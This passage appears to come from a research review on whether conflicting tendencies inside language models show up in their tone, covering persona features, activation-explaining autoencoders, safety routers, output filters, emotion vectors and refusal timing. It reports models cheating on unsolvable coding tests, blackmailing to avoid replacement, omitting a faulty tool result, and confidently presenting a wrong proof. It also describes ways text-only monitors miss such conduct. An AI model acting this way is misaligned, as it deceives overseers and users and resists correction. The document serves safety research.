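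Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar changes in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and identifying as an assistant. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Amplifying randomly chosen features had almost no such effect. But the features that changed most were not the ones that worked best in steering, so a large rise in a feature is not enough to show that it caused a new voice.

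### Conflict or replacement

The fine-tuning results fit replacement fairly well, since features for one character became stronger while features for another became weaker. The default character also seems to have remained available, because Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code by training the model on just 120 examples of secure code. Harmful training may instead damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether the assistant can turn harmful while that ability stays intact.

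Characters can also mix. In the work on the Assistant Axis, many answers showed traits of a role while the model still identified itself as an AI. Zeng and colleagues tested mixtures by steering Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one stayed strong while the other weakened in 67, and both weakened considerably in 40. Two active tendencies can therefore be compatible. However, the experiment used the strongest steering setting and doesn't show how often such clashes occur in ordinary replies.

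A few changes of voice look more like conflict between objectives. Amplifying the Gemma feature produced a self-proclaimed "harmful assistant" that proposed cruel plans but sometimes added a disclaimer that they were hypothetical. The disclaimers may have come from safety training that was still active, or they may have become part of the character. Vetter and colleagues did not test which explanation was right.

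Zeng and colleagues describe a clearer case in gpt-oss-20b. The model would not produce the examples needed for an "evil" vector, so the researchers took the vector from a version that someone else had trained to be less ethical. Adding it made the original model's answers much more malicious on average, but the model still refused some requests. In those cases, it began reasoning towards harmful content, identified it as harmful, and returned to its safety policy.

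That turn fits the claim about tone better than ordinary drift does, because the researchers were pushing the model towards one kind of answer while its safety training favoured another. But they did not count these turns or trace them to particular features, and the push came from outside the model. The change also happened in the reasoning, so a monitor that read only the final answer would have seen an ordinary refusal.

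## Sudden switches with no conflict: wrong languages, filters and changed models

A model can abruptly change language because it has misjudged the user. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic and other languages. Anthropic's researchers traced this to faulty training data, and their explanation doesn't involve a second objective. A chat service can also change the tone from outside the model, by sending a message to a different model, adding instructions the user can't see, or deleting an answer.

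### An English message answered in Russian

In one example, a distressed user wrote in English at three in the morning that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

Anthropic found signs of Russian in the model's activations before the word "vodka", the seemingly obvious clue. For the earlier word "next", a tool that describes activations in words produced "the text opens with Russian". For "sitting", which also comes before "vodka", it described a message in broken English, probably translated from Russian.

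The tool was a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic had also used one, under the name "activation oracle", on the triangle problem that Opus 4.6 kept answering with 48. The method also helped explain why the model didn't report a discrepancy in a tool's output, and auditors have used it to look for hidden objectives.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a compact code and then rebuilds the input from that code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version in which the code is ordinary text. This version uses three copies of the same language model.

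The first copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which one activation takes the place of the numbers for a word. It writes four or five short snippets describing the activation. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only those snippets and produces a new list of numbers. The closer this list is to the original activation, the better the score.

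The score compares the reconstructor's average squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

score = 1 − (reconstruction error / error of the average guess)

If the average guess has an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The copies need training to do this, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then made the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned to use them better. A penalty for moving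 too far from the original writing style helped keep the text readable.

Editing a description of the target model's activation can change what the model writes. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

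### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

The score does not directly reward true descriptions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it.

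A robustness test that Lek and colleagues cite raises a more serious problem. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, their scores were similar, at 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second one's claims were still implausible. Even for the first one, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

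One possible reason is that Claude's false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which helps a reconstructor a great deal. Subject matter also helps, and the score seems to depend much more on the general subject than on individual facts. When Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims one at a time, only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction, though the true share is probably higher because the test was not very sensitive.

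Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. In the vodka example, the word "Russian" might help the reconstructor no matter whether the activation represents a belief about the user, a readiness to write in Russian or just a Russian theme, so a good score would not show which one it represents.

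The descriptions still contain useful information. When Lek and colleagues gave them to another model without the source text and asked it questions about that text, it answered 79% to 86% correctly across 12 tasks, one of which concerned language. In the robustness test, the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, and reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. Training can evidently remove some irrelevant wording, even though it leaves many false claims in place.

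Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes and for claims that recur across several tokens. They found that recurring claims were more often true, but could check only claims about the text. A claim that the model believes the user is Russian is about the model's processing, so it needs support from another method.

### Independent evidence for the language case

The best independent evidence from inside the model is a feature that researchers found with a sparse autoencoder, which, unlike the verbalizer, does not write descriptions. The feature represented Russia and raised the scores of words such as "Russia" and "Moscow". According to Anthropic, it became active on the word "next", where the verbalizer's description had also mentioned Russian.

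The researchers also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" was not necessary for the switch. Other parts of the message could have suggested a Russian speaker, though.

They then searched the descriptions for language names in five conversations where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the language that the model later used appeared persistently, long before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer that invented languages at random would not have matched the later output so consistently.

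Based on early signs, the researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language training prompts into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language. They later found training examples of this kind.

Such examples could produce the behaviour. Suppose a Russian speaker asks how to open a padlock, and the training example pairs an English translation of the question with the original Russian answer. Another example pairs a question translated from Korean with a Korean answer. The model can predict the language of the answer only from traces of the original language in the English question, so training rewards it for inferring the user's first language from small clues. It may then make the same kind of inference about someone who wrote in English from the start.

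This evidence supports the explanation much better than the verbalizer's text could alone. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the faulty pairs and see whether the switches stopped. Researchers could also change "Russian" to "English" in the description, as they did with the rabbit, and check whether the model's reply changed to English.

### One mistaken belief

On this account, the model answered in Russian because it wrongly inferred that Russian was the user's first language. That mistake does not require a second, competing objective, so the switch is not evidence of a conflict. Similarly, a person who mistakes an English tourist for a Russian one may greet them in Russian without feeling torn.

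The researchers did not report how probability was divided between English and Russian at the start of the reply, and they compared Russian only with other foreign languages. So a tendency to answer in English could also have been active, which would count as internal conflict in the narrow sense. But both tendencies could have served the same objective of answering in the user's language, with the model uncertain only about which language that was. Claude Opus 5 had a similar problem when it switched between two answers to one probability question.

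In other language switches, tokens from the right and wrong languages do compete to be the next token. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B at points where the software might sample a token from the wrong language. It found that the wrong-language token had the highest probability 57% of the time, while a token from the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token would therefore not prevent most of these switches, but blocking tokens from the wrong language could.

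These rankings don't show how close the tokens' probabilities were, because a token ranked third may still be very unlikely. They also don't show that the two languages served different objectives.

### Messages that another model answered

In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a different model sometimes answered their emotional messages. The Decoder describes the other model as more restrictive and reports that ChatGPT did not tell users about the switch. Users identified one of the replacement models as "gpt-5-chat-safety". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides".

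OpenAI confirmed that it was testing a safety router, a program that chooses which model answers. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. It chose separately for each message, and any switch was temporary. Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

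With this kind of routing, a warm conversation could contain one formal reply and then become warm again. The router balances two of the company's aims, giving users the model they chose and taking extra care with vulnerable people, but it picks the model before that model starts to write. The user would see a sudden change even if each model kept to its usual register.

The most useful log would record which model wrote each reply. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a pseudonymous author, reports that technical data from the service showed messages going to the safety model. Asking ChatGPT which model wrote a puzzling reply is less reliable than checking such a log, because the question is a new message and the router might send it to a different model.

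This router chose a model for each message, so it would explain a change between replies better than a break halfway through one. For example, it could not have produced Haiku's switch from an answer to a refusal. If the log lists the same model before and after a shift, routing is not the cause, but the shift could still have several other explanations.

### Reminders in long conversations

A service can also keep the same model but change its instructions. Claude users have shared the unverified text of a "long conversation reminder" that forbids the model to open with praise and allows emojis only if the user asks for them. If a service adds such a reminder, the cheerful compliments a user is used to might disappear from one reply to the next without any visible explanation.

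Anthropic describes a similar technique in its notes for developers. A developer can add a system message partway through a conversation and make it apply only to the current turn. The message stays in the history, but the model doesn't read it on later turns. Such a message could change the tone of one reply without affecting the next.

Those notes explain what developers can do, but they don't show which reminders Anthropic's own apps add. The company's published prompts aren't enough to determine this either. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the pages for current models contain only one version of the core prompt, which the apps use in some chats with web search turned off.

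To identify a reminder as the cause, researchers would need a log of everything the model received, including messages hidden from the user. They could then run the same conversation many times with and without the reminder. If the compliments disappeared only when the reminder was present, the reminder caused the change.

That result would not rule out internal conflict, because the reminder may create it. Suppose the user has asked for a compliment at the start of every reply, which the reminder forbids. If one instruction raises the score of the first word and the other lowers it, the change of tone has an outside cause and also involves internal conflict. A request for emojis would not create this conflict, because the shared text allows them when a user asks.

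The log alone can't show whether this happened, since contradictory instructions often failed to push the first token in opposite directions in Zeng's experiments.

### Filters that replace an answer

DeepSeek's chatbot has produced an even more abrupt change. Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the chatbot began an answer, then replaced it with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." Questions about the Uyghur minority had the same result. In a test by DW, an answer about Taiwan's status disappeared within seconds, and the chatbot suggested talking about something else.

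A language model can't remove words that have already reached the user's screen, so the deletion must have involved other software. DeepSeek does not seem to have explained publicly how this works, but researchers have studied the data that five Chinese chat services, including DeepSeek, exchange with users' devices. They found blocking when the user sends a question, when the service searches for information, and when the model produces an answer.

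Someone watching the screen has a good clue that a filter is responsible, but a monitor that reads only the saved conversation may not. If the service saves the replacement and discards the original, the replacement looks like an ordinary refusal. To tell the difference, the monitor would need the model's raw output, with the time of each token, and a record of what the user saw. If the raw output continues in an even tone while the screen shows a stock refusal, the filter caused the shift. The model wrote the refusal if it is already in the raw output.

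When DW asked four further questions in Chinese, the chatbot ignored three and answered the other, about Taiwan's political parties, with official slogans. That answer stayed on the screen, so the model may have learned the slogans in training. Stock language on the same subject in the same app could therefore come from either the model or a filter, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which.

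Some services label refusals in the data they return, so a monitor doesn't have to recognise them by their wording. Anthropic, for example, documents a field called "stop_details" for refusal responses. But a label helps explain a change of tone only if it also identifies what stopped the answer. Even if a filter stopped it, the model may still have had an internal conflict. It might have been close to refusing when the filter removed its answer, and only the raw output and the model's probabilities could show this.

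## Conflict that leaves the tone unchanged

A language model can cheat on a programming task in calm, methodical prose while researchers strengthen its internal representation of desperation. It can also fail to mention that a tool's output disagrees with its own arithmetic, with no change in style. A monitor that reads only the text would overlook both. It is harder to say whether either case involves a conflict that the monitor missed, because a strong internal reaction does not have to involve two competing tendencies.

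### How Anthropic built 171 emotion vectors

The programming result comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the model's activations that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged each emotion's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average.

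To reduce the influence of things unrelated to emotion, the researchers also ran neutral texts through the model, found the directions along which those activations varied most, and removed these directions from every vector. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an average of (6, 5) for the desperate stories and (4, 2) for all stories. The difference is (2, 3). If neutral texts varied mainly in the first number, the researchers would set the first number of the difference to zero, leaving (0, 3).

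The researchers then checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents, and each vector was most active on passages that expressed the matching emotion. In another check, they varied only the dose in a message from a user who reported taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

Steering with the vectors also affected the model's choices. The model chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Hong (2026) repeated this part of the work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller open model. Nine of eleven checks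 passed, though steering worked differently in one notable way.

Readings taken just before a reply correlated strongly with readings during the reply (r = 0.87), so a monitor could give a warning before the model writes any text. But the vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the current passage, which may be the user's or a story character's, so a "desperate" reading can be high simply because the model is reading someone else's desperate email.

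### Cheating with and without outbursts

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes Sonnet 4.5's behavior on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. In one, it had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut.

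Such a shortcut could pass every test if the test lists were all evenly spaced, like 2, 4, 6, 8. Instead of adding up all the items, the function could multiply the number of items by the average of the first and last, which gives 4 × 5 = 20. For the list 2, 3, 9, 8, it would still return 20, but the real total is 22.

The "desperate" reading was low during the model's first attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

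To test whether the vector influenced the cheating, the researchers steered the model on similar tasks. It cheated more often when they added "desperate" and less often when they added "calm". Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating and made the text obviously agitated. The output included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", a question about whether it was supposed to cheat, and a celebration in capitals when the tests passed. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed, with no visible emotion.

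A related experiment suggests how strong such steering can be. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this rate to 72%, and steering it the opposite way reduced it to 0%. These blackmail rates don't measure how often the model cheated on the programming tasks.

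Both kinds of steering made the model cheat more, but a detector tuned to capitals and exclamation marks would have caught only the agitated runs. The runs it missed would still matter, because the steering in them was strong enough to change what the model did.

The difference may come from the vocabulary that each vector promotes. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "calm" vector lowers the scores of several swear words, so subtracting it should raise them. The "desperate" vector raises the scores of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", which are unlikely to appear in a discussion of running times. The tone may depend mostly on these direct effects on vocabulary, while the cheating may depend mostly on effects that pass through later layers. The word lists fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

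The result comes from adding a vector artificially, and desperation that arises from repeated failure may come with more outward signs. Anthropic also reports composed prose only "in some cases", but Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, treats the absence of visible desperation as the general result.

Agitation is not a consistent sign of misconduct in the other experiments either. Reducing the "nervous" vector made the early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmail more often, as if it had become less hesitant. Peiris points out that in Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions during tasks, and vectors for unpleasant emotions reduced them. A monitor that looked for distress could therefore give its lowest suspicion scores to a model that was confidently misbehaving.

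### Whether desperation counts as conflict

The programming task may well have produced internal conflict. Training presumably gave the model tendencies both to make tests pass and to write functions that work, and these favour different code when the model considers the shortcut.

The "desperate" vector seems to shift the balance between these two tendencies, but it is not itself one of them. It was also active when the model noticed that it was using up its token budget in a long coding session. Running short of tokens puts pressure on a model but doesn't necessarily create a conflict between its objectives.

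Peiris doubts that the vectors represent emotions and suggests that they partly track situations, such as having few options left. One Mythos Preview transcript fits this idea. The model was trying to prove something unprovable, and its "desperate" reading rose during the genuine attempts. The reading dropped when the model settled on a trivial approach and rose again briefly when it questioned that approach. Readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" then increased as it confidently presented a wrong proof. Readings taken only at the final answer would not have been alarming.

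Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, strengthening the desperation should have made the text look desperate. This argument is weak because it depends on the assumption that whatever drives a model's behaviour must show in its tone. The composed cheating can be explained just as easily by desperation that did not show in the tone.

Goldenberg and Gross, in a separate criticism, regard the vectors as representations of what emotion words mean, and see no evidence that the vectors reorganise the model's processing the way fear or anger reorganises a person's. The steering results hold even if both criticisms are right, but each criticism makes it harder to infer from a high reading that objectives were competing.

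The composed runs therefore show that a hidden influence can increase cheating without changing the tone. They count as conflicts without a change of tone only if a tendency to solve the task honestly was still active. Intermediate rates, such as 72% for blackmail, do not show whether it was, because the tests covered several scenarios and the model may have behaved consistently within each one. To find out, researchers would need to identify a direction for honest problem-solving, measure it when the model considers the shortcut, and check that strengthening it reduces cheating.

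### A tool said 492 and the model said 491

A reply from Claude Opus 4.6 gives better evidence of competing objectives. A user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The system prompt had described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but it had also instructed the model to report results accurately.

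Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the reply with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and then reused that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and a feature for a number ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both values, but more strongly to its own.

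This fits the definition of internal conflict because the two values favoured different digits at the same point in the text. The tone did not change. However, both values may have served the same objective of giving the right answer.

A conflict over honesty would be more serious. The user received the correct number but did not learn that the tool was faulty. The model could have reported 491 and added that the tool had given a different number, so its choice of digit did not determine whether it would mention the problem. To show a conflict over disclosure, researchers would need evidence that a tendency to mention the discrepancy was active and that something suppressed it.

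The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception and to an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers conclude that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not been planning to deceive. This is less certain than the account of the digits, because the attribution graph tested only the numbers and the autoencoder's descriptions often contain false claims.

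In the triangle transcript, the same model's outburst began only after it started commenting on its mistake. Here it did not comment on 492, and no outburst followed. Two transcripts are not much evidence, but they fit the idea that the tone depends on whether the model writes about a discrepancy.

### An objection that the model did not write

A different method found a similar pattern. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. For each layer, the researchers estimated how small changes in an activation affect the model's final activations at that token and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. The reading is then

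reading = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation, J is the table of average effects, norm rescales the result, and W converts it into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Because J is an average over many contexts, a word can rank highly even if the model never writes it in the current context.

In another transcript, Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong value with the correct one. The lens listed "hiding" before the tool returned anything and "secret" immediately after the wrong value appeared. The early "hiding" reflected the system prompt's description of tool calls as private, and the same may be true of "secret", so neither word is good evidence of a plan to deceive.

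An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 had better controls. The researchers asked the model to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. Where it had a clear preference, they wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the other option. Immediately after the forced choice, "BUT" ranked highly in the lens. This effect was much weaker when the text they wrote chose the preferred option, made a plain factual error, or made an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference. It was also much weaker in the base model, before assistant training.

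This internal objection almost never appeared in the text. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had not preferred, and in 11% it ended its reply. In the one remaining case, it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. When the researchers forced an error instead, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped, and it defended the error only 3% of the time.

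"BUT" was therefore strongest where the model was least likely to correct itself, so it is a poor predictor of a visible change of course, though it may be a good sign of disagreement with the text so far. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's late refusal of the bomb puzzle, by contrast, the harmful-request features helped produce a written "However".

The forced choices are nearly a clear case of conflict that the tone does not reveal. A tendency to object and a tendency to defend the words already on the page favour different continuations, and the controls rule out a general reaction to words the model did not choose. The evidence still lacks a steering test on these replies. If strengthening "BUT" made the model object openly, that would show that the reading reflected a real tendency to object and not just the mismatch.

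A conflict could exist even if the lens reading contains no such word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens. The representations it is designed to find also make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. A well-practised habit could compete with another tendency in the rest of that activity.

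### A warning signal in one small model

A monitor with access to a model's activations might detect a conflict that the tone hides. Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, reports that this depends on the model. Of six models with up to 7 billion parameters, only three followed instructions well enough for the test. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini showed an internal spike 57 tokens before it committed to a wrong answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave wrong answers with no spike.

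In the main example, the models had to take 8, double it, subtract 4, and multiply by the number of steps so far. Ruddell counts three steps, which gives 12 × 3 = 36. In a misleading version of the prompt, reading the problem also counted as a step, which led the models to 12 × 4 = 48. Ruddell's "trajectory tension" measure reached 2,806 in Phi-3 with the misleading prompt and 1,582 with a helpful one. The spike began at token 37, and the model committed to 48 at token 94. Mistral committed at token 10, and its tension stayed flat at 739.

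Tension measures how abruptly a model's activations change as it writes. Ruddell describes a closely related measure as relative acceleration, but the exact formulas are available only on request. Two competing answers might cause an abrupt change, but so could an unfamiliar instruction. The measure does not identify two tendencies or show which continuations they favour, so a spike is not enough to establish internal conflict, and conflict may be present without one.

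Whether 48 was a mistake is also debatable, because the misleading prompt redefined "step" and 48 is correct under that definition. Phi-3's spike may have been a reaction to the odd definition instead of a sign that it was about to make an error.

The 57-token warning came from a single run in which the model always took its most likely token. When Ruddell sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 0.7, Phi-3 showed a spike in only 17 of them, or 34%. It committed to an answer in 48 replies, 31 of them without a warning spike. The repeated test of Mistral used the base model, not the instruction-tuned one from the main comparison.

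Ruddell concludes that training before release sets the signal and that light fine-tuning cannot change it. In a second problem, the misleading prompt multiplied Phi-3's reading by about 68 but the base Mistral model's by only 1.3. After light fine-tuning, Mistral's ratios were still close to 1.

In one fine-tuned version of Mistral, the readings behind the ratio fell from 111 to 2.3 with the helpful prompt and from 144 to 2.2 with the misleading prompt. The ratio stayed near 1 even though both readings shrank by a factor of about fifty or more, so fine-tuning clearly affected what the measure responds to. Ruddell also runs a company that sells assessments based on this method. The study is a reason to test internal monitors separately on each model, but it is too small to show how common silent errors are.

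### Whether training could hide the signs

Developers may prefer models that do not swear or panic, and could train them to stop. Anthropic warns that such training might remove the outward signs without removing the underlying representations. A model could then learn to mask its internal states, which Anthropic worries would be a form of deception that might spread to other situations. If the model did learn this, training would hide trouble that used to be visible, and a fall in expressed distress would no longer show that the model was under less pressure.

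Anthropic reports no experiment that tests this conjecture. The steering results support one premise of the argument by showing that a representation can influence behaviour without being visible in the text, but they do not show that training against emotional language would produce this state.

Some related evidence suggests that training can change internal representations along with the text. The training that turned Sonnet 4.5 into an assistant weakened the activity of intense emotion vectors such as "exasperated" and strengthened "gloomy" and "reflective". In an experiment from the work on the Jacobian lens, researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. It then behaved less dishonestly in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal readings. Removing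 those representations mostly reversed the improvement.

But that experiment taught a model to express something, and teaching it to hold something back may work differently. To test this directly, researchers could give impossible programming tasks to two copies of the same model. Training would penalise emotional language in one copy and an unrelated habit of style, such as overusing bullet points, in the other. If the first copy's prose became calmer but its "desperate" readings stayed the same and it cheated as often, the training would have hidden the signs. To test the larger worry about deception, researchers would also have to check whether that copy had become less honest on unrelated tasks.

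## Transcripts of models pushed between incompatible demands

A single transcript can show whether a conflict changed the tone of a reply, but not whether such changes are common. Larger collections give a better idea. The largest, from the 2025 stress test by Zhang and colleagues, has more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. Models answered these requests in very different styles, and the differences seem to depend more on the model and the subject than on the conflict.

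### How the stress test worked

The values came from a list of 3,307 earlier researchers had found in Claude's conversations with users. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write a request for each pair that called for a trade-off. The models then wrote two more versions of each request, each leaning strongly towards one of the values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The process produced over 410,000 usable requests, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct.

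Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered the requests. For each of the two values in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of answers from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), then matched every reply to a point on the scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on whichever value divided them more. If six models score 1 and six score 5, the average is 3 and every model is 2 points from it, so the disagreement is 2. A disagreement of 1.5 or more counted as high, which is possible only if at least two models are 3 or more points apart. On more than 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models differed meaningfully.

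A high score is only weak evidence of conflict inside any one model, because six models that always help and six that always refuse would also produce a high score.

An acceptable answer was also usually possible when values clashed. Three judge models checked the OpenAI models' replies against OpenAI's published rules. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five replies passed 76.1% of the time and all five failed 1.1% of the time. On requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five failed 5.1% of the time. These figures are approximate because any two judges agreed on only about 68% to 77% of replies.

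### The same clash, different refusals

Zhang and colleagues also sorted replies to the high-disagreement requests by how fully the model complied or refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of these requests. They report in their summary that Claude models refused up to seven times as often as other models, but typically explained their concerns and suggested alternatives. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate of direct refusals without elaboration. The OpenAI models were more likely to reply with little more than "I can't help with that" on chemical risks than on other subjects.

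Some refusals contained no stock phrases. One user, grieving on their late father's birthday, asked for a letter in his voice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged the user's loss and their success at medical school, but said it did not "feel comfortable writing as if I were your actual father". Two other Claude models answered similarly. The request created a conflict between comforting the user and being honest about who was writing, but a detector based on stock refusal phrases could easily miss these replies.

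Some blunt refusals probably came from outside the model. Claude 4 Opus refused far more requests about biology than about other subjects, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a separate safety classifier. In one case, the classifier blocked a request for a synthetic biology study plan that posed no weapons risk.

The stress test doesn't establish a link between conflicting values and stock language. Every request contained a conflict, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not measure register. Their three versions of each request could support a partial test. If a model used more stock wording as the user pushed harder for one value, the conflict would be a plausible cause, though a harder push can also make a request look more harmful.

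Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave nine models the same requests with no stated motive, a harmless motive or a harmful one. For example, a user asked for classic jokes either to compile a light-hearted book or to offend people. When a request looked harmless on its own, models often complied if the motive was harmless and shifted towards refusal if it was harmful. But a harmful motive may simply weaken the tendency to help, so the refusals need not reflect a conflict between objectives.

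Zheng and colleagues also looked for "partial compliance", in which a reply seems cooperative but stays vague and contains no refusal wording. This was the least common kind of refusal when the motive was harmful. The 480 people in their user study preferred it to the other kinds, but the reward models they tested often ranked it lowest. If developers changed the reward models to match users' preferences, explicit refusals could become rarer, and a monitor would lose one of its easiest signals to detect.

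### Replies that begin by helping and then decline

The padlock reply starts to help before it refuses. Howard and colleagues looked for replies of roughly this kind when they tested seven open models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They used the replies generated by always choosing the most likely token, with a limit of 128 tokens. A panel of three judge models classed 8,512 of these replies as refusals. In 31 of those refusals (0.36%), the model complied in the first clause and explicitly declined in a later one.

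Annotators labelled only the 766 of the 8,512 replies that a program had failed to recognise as refusals in at least one run. The program matched opening words against known refusal phrases, so the replies it did recognise are unlikely to have begun by complying.

The seven models wrote 2,650 replies each, or 18,550 in total, and about 0.17% of these turned in this way. The count excludes replies that declined only after the 128th token. It also does not measure how often such turns occur when the software samples tokens at random, as chat services usually do.

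The median explicit refusal began 22 tokens into the reply, and 30 of the 31 began within 64 tokens. In 29 cases, the model declined before providing anything the user had asked for. In the other two, it gave part of the answer first, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in its late refusal of the bomb puzzle.

All but one of the 31 replies came from two small Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma models often followed the same sequence of offering to help, mentioning safety guidelines and then declining. If a model has learned the offer and the refusal as a single formula, the shift from one to the other is not evidence that it changed course.

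Further sampling gives another reason for doubt. Howard and colleagues drew ten replies to each of the 31 prompts at a temperature of 2, and 104 of the 310 replies (34%) were coherent and did not refuse. The rate was similar across all the refusals the program had missed, most of which had not begun by complying. A turn from helping to declining was therefore no better than other unusual wording as a sign that the outcome was unsettled.

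Temperature also affected how much stock language appeared. The researchers sampled Qwen2.5-7B's replies to harmful prompts that it had refused when always choosing the most likely next token. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduced the share of refusals with a standard opening from 75.8% to 51.1%, but the share of replies that were refusals fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. A monitor that relied on standard openings would therefore have missed many more refusals at the higher temperature.

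### When the outcome settles

The 22-token figure measures when a refusal became visible, but the outcome may have been settled long before then. In all seven of Howard and colleagues' models, a simple probe on the last token of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether the model would refuse.

When the prompt leaves the outcome open, resampling can show where in the reasoning it is settled. Yamaguchi and colleagues regenerated the rest of a model's text ten times after each sentence of reasoning and scored every final answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific compliance. The standard deviation of the ten scores measures how uncertain the outcome still is at that point. It is 0 if all ten answers score the same and 0.5, the maximum, if five score 0 and five score 1.

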